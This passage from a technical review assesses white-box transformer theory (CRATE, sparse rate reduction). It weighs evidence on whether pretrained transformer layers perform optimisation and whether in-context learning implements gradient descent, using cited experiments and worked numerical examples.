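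Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.42% to 86.81%, or 39 more correct images out of 10,000. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 326.09 to 318.91. Training took 2.0 and 1.5 times as long, respectively. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. Even a reliable gain could be explained by the extra information about the tokens available to the new attention step. Zhou and Yang warn that a tighter bound does not imply higher accuracy, and they do not claim that separately learned layers descend on one shared objective.

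### The framework as a design guide

Defenders of the white-box approach can reply that this criticism judges the theory by the wrong standard. Yu and colleagues say that competing with heavily engineered transformers was not their goal. They allow any part to be replaced if the replacement keeps "the same conceptual role", and they present the framework as a source of guidelines for new architectures. Buchanan and colleagues likewise offer "guiding principles" and say that the framework leads to simpler and more efficient designs.

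ToST is the best example in favour of the white-box models. Its attention operator, derived from a bound on the coding rate, avoids comparing pairs of tokens and worked reasonably well on images and text. This result is useful whether or not a trained ToST lowers the coding rate at every layer. CRATE-α is less persuasive because much of its improvement came from restoring features of the ordinary transformer block.

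The reply successfully defends the framework's usefulness, but it means that accuracy no longer counts as evidence for the theory. If an ordinary MLP can replace a sparse-coding step because it plays the same conceptual role, then almost any successful block can count as an application of the framework. A design guide should be judged by whether it leads to good designs more often than other methods do, and a few successful models are not enough to show that.

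### Three meanings of "white-box"

Researchers use "white-box" for at least three properties of a model. One is that each operator has a derivation, and another is that the learned weights have a stated role, such as spanning the subspace that contains a group of tokens. The strongest is that a person can predict what the model will do.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. A least-squares model with a million inputs has an exact derivation and a clear role for each coefficient, but nobody could predict its output without doing the calculation. Conversely, a person might learn to predict a simple network's behaviour without knowing of any objective behind it.

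Yu and colleagues call CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable", mainly meaning that its operators can be derived mathematically. The earlier sections support this claim for the theoretical block, subject to its approximations, but less well for the trained network, whose output matrix is not constrained by the derivation. Experiments are needed to establish whether the weights play their stated roles and whether people can predict the model's behaviour.

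### Segmentation without segmentation labels

*Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence about the roles of the weights in image models. Earlier researchers had found that a ViT's attention maps outline objects when it is trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, but not when it is trained only to classify. Yu and colleagues asked whether CRATE's design could produce such outlines when trained only to classify.

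They trained CRATE and ViT with the same data, optimiser and number of steps. Both networks include a class token, an extra token whose final state goes to the classifier. They made a mask from the attention this token gave to each patch in the next-to-last layer, without any training on outlined objects. They scored the masks on PASCAL VOC 2012 by their overlap with the true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match. They also applied MaskCut, a method that finds objects from a network's token representations, to COCO photographs.

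| Model | Training | Overlap on VOC | Mask precision on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | Classification | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| CRATE-Base | Classification | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Small | Classification | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | Classification | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 27.3 | 1.8 |

CRATE beat the ViTs trained only to classify and came fairly close to DINO on VOC. CRATE's lead over ViT on VOC shrank from 9.8 points for the small models to 4.4 for the larger ones. All scores on COCO were very low, but CRATE's rose in deeper layers, which fits the idea that each layer improves the grouping of tokens.

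The team then swapped parts between the small models. Putting CRATE's attention into a ViT raised the overlap on VOC from 14.1 to 22.0. Putting in the ISTA step instead of the attention raised it to 18.4. The attention accounted for most of the effect on VOC, but CRATE's small lead on COCO depended on both parts.

This suggests a simpler explanation than sparse rate reduction. CRATE's attention uses one matrix for both queries and keys, so each token attends most strongly to tokens whose projections align with its own. That alone might make attention follow the outlines of objects. Other objectives, such as the one behind the p-Laplacian transformer, also lead to a shared query and key matrix. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the attention design matters, but weaker evidence for sparse rate reduction.

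Yu and colleagues also looked for heads with recognisable meanings. They picked four by inspecting an image of a horse and found that the same heads highlighted legs, bodies, faces and ears in other pictures. This makes it plausible that some subspaces correspond to parts of objects. However, the theory did not predict which parts, and hand-picked examples cannot show how many heads have such clear meanings.

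CRATE-α also outlines objects. Yang and colleagues report mask precision on COCO of 1.1 for the Base version and 1.4 for the Large version, compared with 1.0 for CRATE-Base. The outlines therefore do not require a token update derived from the original objective.

### Neurons in white-box language models

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* provides a narrow test of predictability. Bai and Ma trained CRATE models and matching GPT-2 models with one to 12 layers on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, using 160 billion tokens for the largest. A neuron here means one entry of the sparse code inside a layer in CRATE, and one hidden unit of the MLP in GPT-2.

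For each neuron, one language model read text excerpts and the neuron's activity on them, then wrote an explanation of what seemed to activate it. Another model predicted the activity from only the explanation and the text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, apparently multiplied by 100. The first version of the test uses a mixture of random and strongly activating excerpts, the second uses only random excerpts, and the third uses much shorter excerpts. Each cell gives CRATE's average score first and GPT-2's second.

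| Layers | Mixed excerpts | Random excerpts | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

CRATE scored higher in every model with more than one layer. Its largest advantage was on random excerpts, which suggests that its neurons more reliably stay inactive on irrelevant text. With 12 layers, its other two advantages were less than half a point.

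Bai and Ma checked whether CRATE's neurons were easier to explain only because the model was smaller or less capable. The 12-layer CRATE has almost the same number of parameters as the six-layer GPT-2, yet it scored higher on all three tests. An earlier checkpoint of CRATE, which predicted text less well, also had less interpretable neurons than the final one. These comparisons make size and lower capability less likely explanations, though the models in the first comparison also differ in depth.

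Bai and Ma also compared CRATE with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a trained model's activity as a sparse code. In models with up to three layers, GPT-2 with an autoencoder scored higher than CRATE on short excerpts but lower on the longer ones. Adding an autoencoder to CRATE raised its score on short excerpts by 34.8 points, compared with 38.1 for GPT-2. Bai and Ma take the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's representations were already better. But CRATE's gain is more than three times the small CRATE models' original score, so building sparsity into the network evidently left much room for improvement.

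Even at CRATE's best average score, about 11 out of 100, the explanations predict little of a typical neuron's activity. Predicting a neuron's activity is also easier than predicting what a whole model will write. Bai and Ma come closer to predicting a model's output when they activate individual neurons by hand and record which next words become more likely. In their examples, the words match the neurons' explanations. A stronger test would be to have people predict the outputs of CRATE and an equally capable ordinary model on new prompts, and compare how often they were right about each.

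## What ordinary pretrained transformers do across their layers

Claim 3 is that ordinary pretrained transformers do something like optimisation across their layers, although nobody derived them from an objective. This is hard to test by computing sparse rate reduction at each layer of a model such as Llama and checking whether it improves, because the objective is not properly defined for separate query, key and value matrices, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a head's query matrix projects tokens onto the first axis of the plane and its value matrix projects them onto the second, then for a token at (1, 0) the formula gives 0.50 bits with the query matrix and 0 bits with the value matrix.

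The test therefore has to use consequences of the theory that don't depend on such a choice. The derivations imply relations between a head's weight matrices, and some also imply how tokens should change with depth.

### Queries and keys

In each head, the product QᵀK determines the attention scores, and the product OV determines what a token receives from the tokens it attends to. The derivations constrain these products differently.

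| Derivation | QᵀK | OV |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE as derived, γ = 1 | Symmetric, no negative eigenvalues | Equal to QᵀK |
| CRATE-N | Symmetric, no negative eigenvalues | Equal to −QᵀK |
| Log-sum-exp energy of one token | Any matrix | Positive multiple of QᵀK |

An asymmetric QᵀK would count against CRATE's attention step but not against the log-sum-exp energy, which only needs the two products to match.

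Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of QᵀK in dozens of pretrained models. They split each matrix M into a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, and compared their squared sizes. Their symmetry score is positive when the symmetric part is larger, and close to zero for a large random matrix. The table gives the median over each model's layers.

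| Model | Training task | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fill in hidden words | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fill in hidden words | 0.47 |
| ModernBERT-base | Fill in hidden words | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next word | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Predict the next word | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | Predict the next word | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | Predict the next word | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Predict the next word | 0.00 |

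The scale of the symmetry score is slightly uncertain because the published formula contains a factor of 2 that would give a perfectly symmetric matrix a score of 2, but Saponati and colleagues state a maximum of 1. The symmetric part accounts for about 76% of the squared size in BERT-base if the maximum is 1, and about 63% if it is 2. Either way, BERT's matrices are partly symmetric, and Llama 3's are no more symmetric than random matrices.

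Saponati and colleagues trace the difference to the training task. When a model learns to fill in hidden words, any two tokens can each serve as context for the other, so training on the pair adds a term to QᵀK and, roughly, that term's transpose. When a model learns to predict the next word, only the earlier token serves as context. The team trained the same 12-layer architecture on both tasks, and QᵀK became more symmetric in the models that filled in hidden words. This explanation concerns how training changes the weights and doesn't require an energy function in the forward pass.

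A symmetric start can also help training. Giving a four-layer model equal query and key matrices at initialization lowered its final loss on Wikipedia from 0.984 to 0.812. With 12 layers, it lowered the loss only from 0.256 to 0.247, and on a smaller dataset of online comments it raised the loss slightly. Models that started symmetric stayed more symmetric than the others, but they lost some symmetry during training, whereas a strict reading of layers as gradient steps requires them to keep it.

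The near-zero scores may have another cause, which Saponati and colleagues do not discuss. Every next-word model in their list with a score of 0.03 or less uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix to save memory. All the others score at least 0.07. Grouped-query attention discourages symmetry because Q and K must read from the same subspace if QᵀK is symmetric, so all the query heads in a group would have to read from one subspace and would largely duplicate one another.

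### Values and outputs

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, plotted the query-key and value-output products for pretrained vision transformers. In a ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet, the query-key diagonal was clearly positive in many heads, while the value-output diagonal tended to be negative. Larger vision transformers showed the same pattern. A head with both properties attends to tokens similar to the current one and subtracts their average from it.

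The positive query-key diagonal fits CRATE, but the negative value-output diagonal has the opposite sign to the derived attention step and fits CRATE-N better. We can't infer from this whether the layer compresses, because the two groups disagree about which sign lowers Rᶜ.

In language models, Trockman and Kolter found a less clear pattern, often with both signs reversed, which still leaves the two diagonals with opposite signs. For attention to descend the log-sum-exp energy, OV must be a positive multiple of QᵀK, so the diagonals would need the same sign. This rough evidence suggests that the typical attention update in both kinds of model points in a direction that increases that energy.

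The evidence is rough because Trockman and Kolter judged the patterns by eye, from plots that show only a corner of each matrix. They also treated the value and output matrices as full-size matrices, which combines all the heads of a layer. A layer could therefore have a negative diagonal overall even if some of its heads had the sign the energy requires.

A negative value-output diagonal is useful, at least as a starting point for training a small image model. A ViT-Tiny initialised with both patterns reached 91.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Making the value-output diagonal positive instead lowered accuracy to 89.65%, and dropping both patterns lowered it to 87.39%.

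*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines a much smaller model, trained to continue numerical sequences in which each vector is a linear function of the previous one plus a constant. One head in its second layer had a query-key product close to the identity and a value-output product close to minus the identity, so the two signs were again opposite. The paper calls it a "negative similarity head". This result comes from a single head in a model trained for one task.

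### The MLP and the whole block

The simplest derivations of an MLP from an energy, such as NRGPT's, require its second weight matrix to be the transpose of its first. In an ordinary MLP, each hidden unit has an input vector, the direction in a token that activates it, and an output vector, which it then adds to the token. The transpose constraint makes these two vectors equal for every unit.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, tested for a weaker form of this relation. They trained language models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, with three random seeds per size, and also examined public models such as OLMo-1B and GPT-2. They scored how symmetric the Jacobian of each MLP's update was, because the Jacobian is symmetric if the update is a plain gradient. As a control, they randomly reassigned writers to readers 999 times, which changes the pairs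 but keeps both sets of vectors. In every model they trained, the real pairing gave a more symmetric Jacobian than any of the 999 reassignments.

Most of the pairs had the opposite sign from those in NRGPT. In the 405-million-parameter models, about 83% of the writers pointed against their readers, so a typical unit pushes a token back along the direction that activated it. This is still compatible with descent, because if A holds the readers and σ is an increasing function, the update x − Aᵀσ(Ax) is a gradient step on a bowl-shaped energy.

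This is the most favourable evidence for Claim 3 among the weight measurements, and it includes a proper control. But the symmetry is far from complete. In the largest models, the squared size of the average Jacobian's antisymmetric part was between 27% and 91% of that of its symmetric part. For a plain gradient, the antisymmetric part would be zero. Normalisation before the MLP could account for some of the asymmetry.

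Oh and colleagues also found the excess symmetry in a simple autoencoder trained on handwritten digits and in small language models trained on text with the words in random order, although a theory of transformers would not predict it in either case. They conclude that it is a general property of trained modules with two separate weight matrices. Good performance also does not require the exact pairing. When they scrambled the writers early in training, the loss returned to normal even though the writers turned only partway back towards their original directions.

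*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) applied a similar analysis to whole blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. About 98% of the eigenvalues of each block's average Jacobian were complex. A plain gradient step has a symmetric Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are all real, so these blocks do not take plain gradient steps. The percentage is little help in judging how far they are from doing so, because 98% to 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of this size are also complex, and even a slight asymmetry can make closely spaced eigenvalues complex.

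Their more informative measure compares the 64 input directions to which a block responds most strongly with the 64 output directions in which it responds. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end. Most of this apparent drift towards gradient steps came from the residual connection, which copies the token and is symmetric. Without it, the overlap never exceeded about 0.20.

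This test is hard for even a derived network to pass, for two reasons. First, a block applies attention and then the MLP. If their Jacobians are the symmetric matrices A and B, the combined update has the Jacobian A + B + BA, which is usually not symmetric. Second, Fernando and Guitchounts gave each block a single token, so nothing moved between tokens. In causal energy minimisation, a token attends to a fixed copy of itself, but their Jacobian is computed by varying that copy too, so it could be asymmetric even for an exact gradient step. The results are strong evidence against each block being one plain gradient step, but weaker evidence against it being two alternating steps.

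*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) reports a cruder intervention. Replacing the MLP's output matrix in Qwen3-0.6B with the transpose of its input matrix raised the largest eigenvalue magnitude at layer 26 from 6.17 to 20,077. This does not show that symmetric MLPs are unstable, because the replacement discarded the trained model's output vectors. It also made each neuron's output vector equal to its input vector, while Oh and colleagues found that most learned output vectors point the other way. Dehmamy and colleagues successfully trained NRGPT with transposed matrices from the start.

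### How the tokens change with depth

If layers steadily compressed their tokens, some measure of spread or dimension should fall from layer to layer. The coding rate R of all the tokens is well defined in any model because it doesn't depend on a choice of subspaces. But sparse rate reduction is higher when R is high relative to the compression term, so a rise or fall in R alone would not test the theory. Other measured quantities tend to change direction partway through the network.

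In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found three stages across the layers. The first five layers stretched some directions about a million times more than others. In the next 15, that ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000, and only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, which expands differences between tokens. In the last 12, the ratio rose back to between 100,000 and a million. OLMo and Gemma had similar stages. An untrained OLMo had them too, so the stages come largely from the architecture and cannot be evidence that the model has learned an objective.

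*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites work by Skean and colleagues, who found an information bottleneck in the middle of language models. Representations from the middle layers often worked better for other tasks than those from the final layers. If every layer improved some measure of representation quality, the final representations should score best on that measure.

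One result does look like steady compression. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied Llama's Jacobians together to see how a small change in the input affects the output. About seven of 4,096 dimensions carried most of the effect, compared with about six in Gemma. In OLMo, training reduced the number from 326 to 42, so the architecture alone does not explain the compression. They also cite a similar narrowing in the vision model DINOv2-Giant, whose later layers made lower-rank updates.

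This narrowing concerns the network's sensitivity to small changes, and the tokens themselves may still occupy many dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into a part that preserves its eigenvalues and a remainder that is always zero for a symmetric matrix. The Jacobian of a plain gradient step is symmetric, so it has no such remainder. Removing the remainder from Llama's Jacobians raised the number of effective dimensions from 7.1 to 45.4, which means that most of the compression in the trained network came from the remainder.

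Measurements of smaller models also do not show convergence. Small gradient steps towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped energy bring nearby starting points closer together. But *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training made the individual layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M more sensitive to small changes in their input. The directions that one layer stretched became less aligned with those the next layer stretched, so the whole network stretched differences only moderately. Small gradient steps on a single bowl-shaped energy could not produce this stretching, though steps on an energy with ridges and several valleys could.

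*Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) tests the more specific idea that transformer layers act like steps of the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix, which turns the vector towards the matrix's principal eigenvector. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, this maximises a known function. In models from the BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, tokens moved slightly towards each layer's principal eigenvector, but the correlation stayed low and did not grow with depth. The paper attributes this partly to the small gap between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues, which makes the power method converge slowly.

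There is also a theoretical reason to expect a reversal near the output. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies a simplified model in which attention drives the tokens towards the minimum of an interaction energy. After one training step on the MLP, the energy can grow exponentially near the last layer. Training favours a useful final arrangement of tokens, which need not be the one with the lowest energy. The theorem shows that a reversal can occur in this idealised model, but it doesn't establish that one occurs in Llama.

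### Reading, skipping and swapping layers

Researchers who study how models use their depth often describe later layers as refining an answer, which sounds a lot like optimisation. The most detailed evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

The first analysis compared each layer's update with the token it was added to. The updates became much smaller relative to the token's size around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. After the first few layers, the updates mostly pointed against the existing token until about the middle of the network, then mostly reinforced it.

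Whichever subspaces one chooses, an exact descent step on the coding rate Rᶜ always opposes the tokens overall, so its sign matches the updates in the first half of the network but not the second. CRATE's derived attention step can only reinforce the tokens overall, so its sign matches only the second half. This comparison is not decisive, because later layers read normalised tokens and so respond mainly to changes in direction, and the cosines don't measure whether those changes improve an objective.

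Next, the team skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers still mattered for the current prediction, but skipping them only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the next-word prediction without producing intermediate results that other tokens use.

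The logit lens applies the model's final classifier to the token at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The intermediate prediction began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, where the updates also changed direction.

Lad and colleagues, cited by Csordás and colleagues, found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, except near the beginning and end. Gromov and colleagues removed half the layers of a model with little effect on its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though it got worse at mathematics. Swapping neighbouring layers would have little effect if they took small steps on the same energy, but also if they made small updates of any other kind. For example, if two linear layers each change a token by at most 5%, swapping them changes the result by at most 0.5%.

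Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use extra layers to solve harder problems. Later layers mattered no more for harder problems than for easier ones, either in competition mathematics or in questions that require several facts, with 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict token representations in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps.

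*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. Later layers were still under-used regardless of model size, training method or task difficulty, although according to the paper, measures of effective depth need better validation. However, when Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers.

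### Why gradual refinement is weak evidence

A prediction can improve at every layer even if no layer takes a gradient step. Suppose the correct answer is the origin of the plane, and each layer multiplies the current point by 0.9 and adds 0.3 times that point rotated by 90°. The first layer moves (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.3), which reduces the distance from the origin from 1 to about 0.95, and each later layer reduces it by about another 5%. But each step moves the point three times as far sideways as inward, and the update is not the gradient of any function because its Jacobian is not symmetric.

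Adding up independent pieces of evidence also produces gradual refinement. One layer might raise a word's score because the word fits the grammar, and another because it fits the topic. The prediction would improve as these contributions accumulated, even if no layer responded to the current error.

Skipping layers can help distinguish this process from gradient descent, in which each step depends on the current position. In the quadratic example from the first section, with μa = ½, each step halves z, so skipping one makes the next twice as large. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer changed later updates relatively little, which fits accumulated evidence better than this kind of descent. Very small steps could also explain the result. With μa = 0.05, the next step would grow by only 5%. But the gradient would then be almost constant over neighbouring layers, making it hard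 to tell descent on an energy from a fixed push in one direction.

The match between shallow and deep models has the same ambiguity. A deeper network that takes smaller steps along a similar path might equally be following a gradient or a spiral more finely.

### What a positive result would look like

In a convincing test of Claim 3, researchers would choose an energy before looking at the representations, specifying which weight matrices enter it and fixing constants such as ε. The energy should then fall across most layers on inputs not used to choose it. It should fall for individual inputs as well as on average, since even RoBERTa's constrained loss curve was smooth only after averaging.

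A falling energy is necessary but not sufficient to show that a transformer's layers perform gradient descent on that energy. For example, E = −‖Z‖² falls as tokens get longer. Csordás and colleagues report that tokens grow rapidly with depth in Llama, as expected when every layer adds to its input. This energy therefore falls over the network as a whole on almost any text, which is unsurprising. But gradient descent also requires the updates to point downhill, which here means along Z, and in much of the first half of the network they point partly against it. The tokens can still grow there because a large enough update lengthens a token even when it partly opposes it.

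So the energy should also predict the direction of each update. Researchers can test this with the cosine between the actual update and the downhill direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so almost any real structure would exceed this chance level. Better controls than random directions are the layer's average update, the same energy in an untrained network, and an energy built from mismatched weights. The reassigned writers of Oh and colleagues are a good model for the mismatched weights. If the energy comes with a preconditioner, researchers should also fix it in advance and require it to be symmetric and positive definite.

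The log-sum-exp energy would be a good starting point because it is well defined for ordinary heads. It predicts the direction of a head's output using only the head's query and key matrices. One could measure the cosine between the predicted and actual outputs on new text, using the same attention weights and normalised tokens, then repeat the measurement with query and key matrices from another head in the layer. Trockman and Kolter observed opposite signs, which suggests that the cosine would often be negative, but their plots are not enough to establish this.

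If the prediction succeeded, it would show that individual heads take steps on their own energies. A stronger form of Claim 3, that the network as a whole optimises something, would need one energy for all the layers, or a rule stated in advance for how the energy changes with depth. Researchers could strengthen either result with interventions, such as moving a token to where the energy has a different slope and checking whether the next update changes as predicted.

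The match would also have to include the part of the update that affects the output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each layer with a simple map that treats every token separately. The map captured most of the update, but the part it missed pointed in different directions and had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions. An energy could also miss this part and still achieve a high average cosine. Replacing the real updates with the predicted ones and measuring the rise in the model's loss would reveal the problem.

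## Transformers that run gradient descent on examples in the prompt

Claim 4 is that, during in-context learning, the forward pass uses gradient descent to fit a predictor for the prompt's task to the examples in the prompt, then applies it to a new input, the query. Gradient descent here optimises the predictor rather than the token matrix, and the predictor exists only implicitly in the network's activations.

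### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest construction. Each example is one token that holds the input x and the output y, and the query token has a zero in place of y. The layer uses linear attention, which has no softmax, and tokens attend only to the examples.

Let the predictor be wx for a single number w, and let its objective be ½Σᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². One gradient step of size μ from w = 0 gives

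w = μ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a query x is

wx = μ Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The right side is an attention sum. The query and key matrices select the x entries, so xᵢx is the attention score. The value matrix selects yᵢ, and the output matrix multiplies by μ.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient at w = 0 is −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10, so one step moves w to 1.0 and the prediction is 3.0. The attention layer computes scores of 3 and 6 and returns 0.1 × (2·3 + 4·6), which is also 3.0.

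A second step has to use the errors that remain after the first. The first layer computes these errors by also updating the example tokens, subtracting the new predictor's output from each y. The y values 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and an identical second layer adds 0.1 × (1·3 + 2·6) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. Gradient descent gives the same prediction, since the gradient at w = 1 is −5 and the step moves w to 1.5. Further layers would approach the exact solution, w = 2, and a prediction of 6.

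In the version by von Oswald and colleagues, the query token accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the final read-out flips the sign. The table shows the y entry of each token.

| | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 |

This network takes exact gradient steps on its predictor, but its token updates are not plain gradient steps. In the first layer, raising the query's x entry by 1 changes the update to its y entry by −1, while changing its y entry has no effect on the update to its x entry. The update's Jacobian is therefore not symmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any function of the token. This means a transformer could satisfy Claim 4 even if it failed every test for a token energy.

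The construction needs x and y in the same token, but a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens to see whether it could combine them. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it had learned to copy each x and its y into one token. The network then performed as well as one gradient step, not two. This worked only when the first layer had a softmax.

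The linear predictor is also a severe restriction, but placing an MLP before the attention layer relaxes it, because the gradient step can then fit a linear model to non-linear features of the input. On sine waves, such a transformer behaved much like an MLP whose output layer had taken one ordinary gradient step.

### What small trained models learn

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They then compared it on 10,000 new problems with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate they could find. They measured the distance between the two predictions and the cosine between the two predictors' sensitivities to the query, which for a linear predictor are its weights. Agreement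 was almost perfect on both measures.

Similar predictions can come from different algorithms, so the team also looked at the layer's weights. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones gave a layer with the same loss. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the team damped both updates and applied them 50 times, the two losses fell together. For this one-layer model, the evidence for Claim 4 is very good because it covers the weights as well as the behaviour.

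*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) makes the result less surprising. It proves that no single linear-attention layer can do better on such problems than one gradient step, so training only had to find the best available layer.

Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer:

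x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X holds the examples' inputs as columns and γ is a learned number. The transformation changes each eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9, which reduces their ratio from 10 to about 2.8. Gradient descent converges faster when the eigenvalues are closer together in this way. For a five-layer model, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, and averaging its weights with the trained model's weights no longer preserved the loss.

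The match also weakened as the architecture became more like a standard transformer. A single softmax head could not reproduce one gradient step. Two heads came closer, because each roughly cancelled the other's unwanted terms, but they still fell short. Layer normalisation reduced accuracy and agreement with gradient descent. The match also depended on the variety of training problems. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 problems did not align with gradient descent, while one trained on 8,192 aligned almost perfectly.

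Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They prove that the best single linear-attention layer then takes a preconditioned gradient step. With n examples and input variances λₖ, it multiplies the gradient of the average loss along direction i by

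1 / ((1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (1/n)Σₖλₖ)

For 20 examples and variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, this factor is 0.82 in the directions with the largest variance and 4.3 in the direction with the smallest. Unlike the unconstrained preconditioners discussed earlier, this one is positive definite and follows from the distribution of the data, so the trained weights could have shown the theory to be wrong.

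Ahn and colleagues tested a related prediction on a linear transformer with three layers. They measured how far each layer's preconditioner was from a multiple of the identity matrix, which would make the step plain gradient descent. That distance stayed constant during training. After they corrected for the covariance of the inputs, it fell towards zero, as the theory predicts. But they had fixed many of the weights at zero so that every possible network takes some kind of preconditioned gradient step. The experiment therefore shows which preconditioner training finds, but not whether training would lead to gradient steps rather than something else. A second experiment with fewer restrictions gave similar preconditioners, along with input transformations like those in GD++.

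Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained ordinary softmax transformers with up to 16 layers. They compared each model with textbook algorithms by the squared difference between predictions and by the distance between weight vectors inferred from those predictions. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, but still not close to it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

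On eight-dimensional problems, the normalised squared difference between the 16-layer model's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, many predictors fit perfectly, and the model matched the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent from zero would also reach if run for long enough. When the outputs contained noise, the model matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

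Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to read intermediate quantities from the transformer's hidden states. In a four-dimensional problem, they could recover Σᵢyᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. That order is equally consistent with gradient descent, whose first step from zero is proportional to Σᵢyᵢxᵢ, and with the direct formula, which multiplies the same sum by a matrix inverse.

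### Faster than gradient descent

The speed at which predictions improve from layer to layer can separate algorithms that end in the same place. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared transformers with gradient descent and with iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the objective. Iterative Newton improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ:

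M ← 2M − MSM, with w = M Σᵢyᵢxᵢ

In the running example, S is 5 and the exact inverse is 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1 gives w = 1.0, the same as the first gradient step. From there the two methods produce these values of w:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Third | 1.750 | 1.875 |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step. Newton's method squares the relative error, so its fourth estimate is as accurate as gradient descent's eighth.

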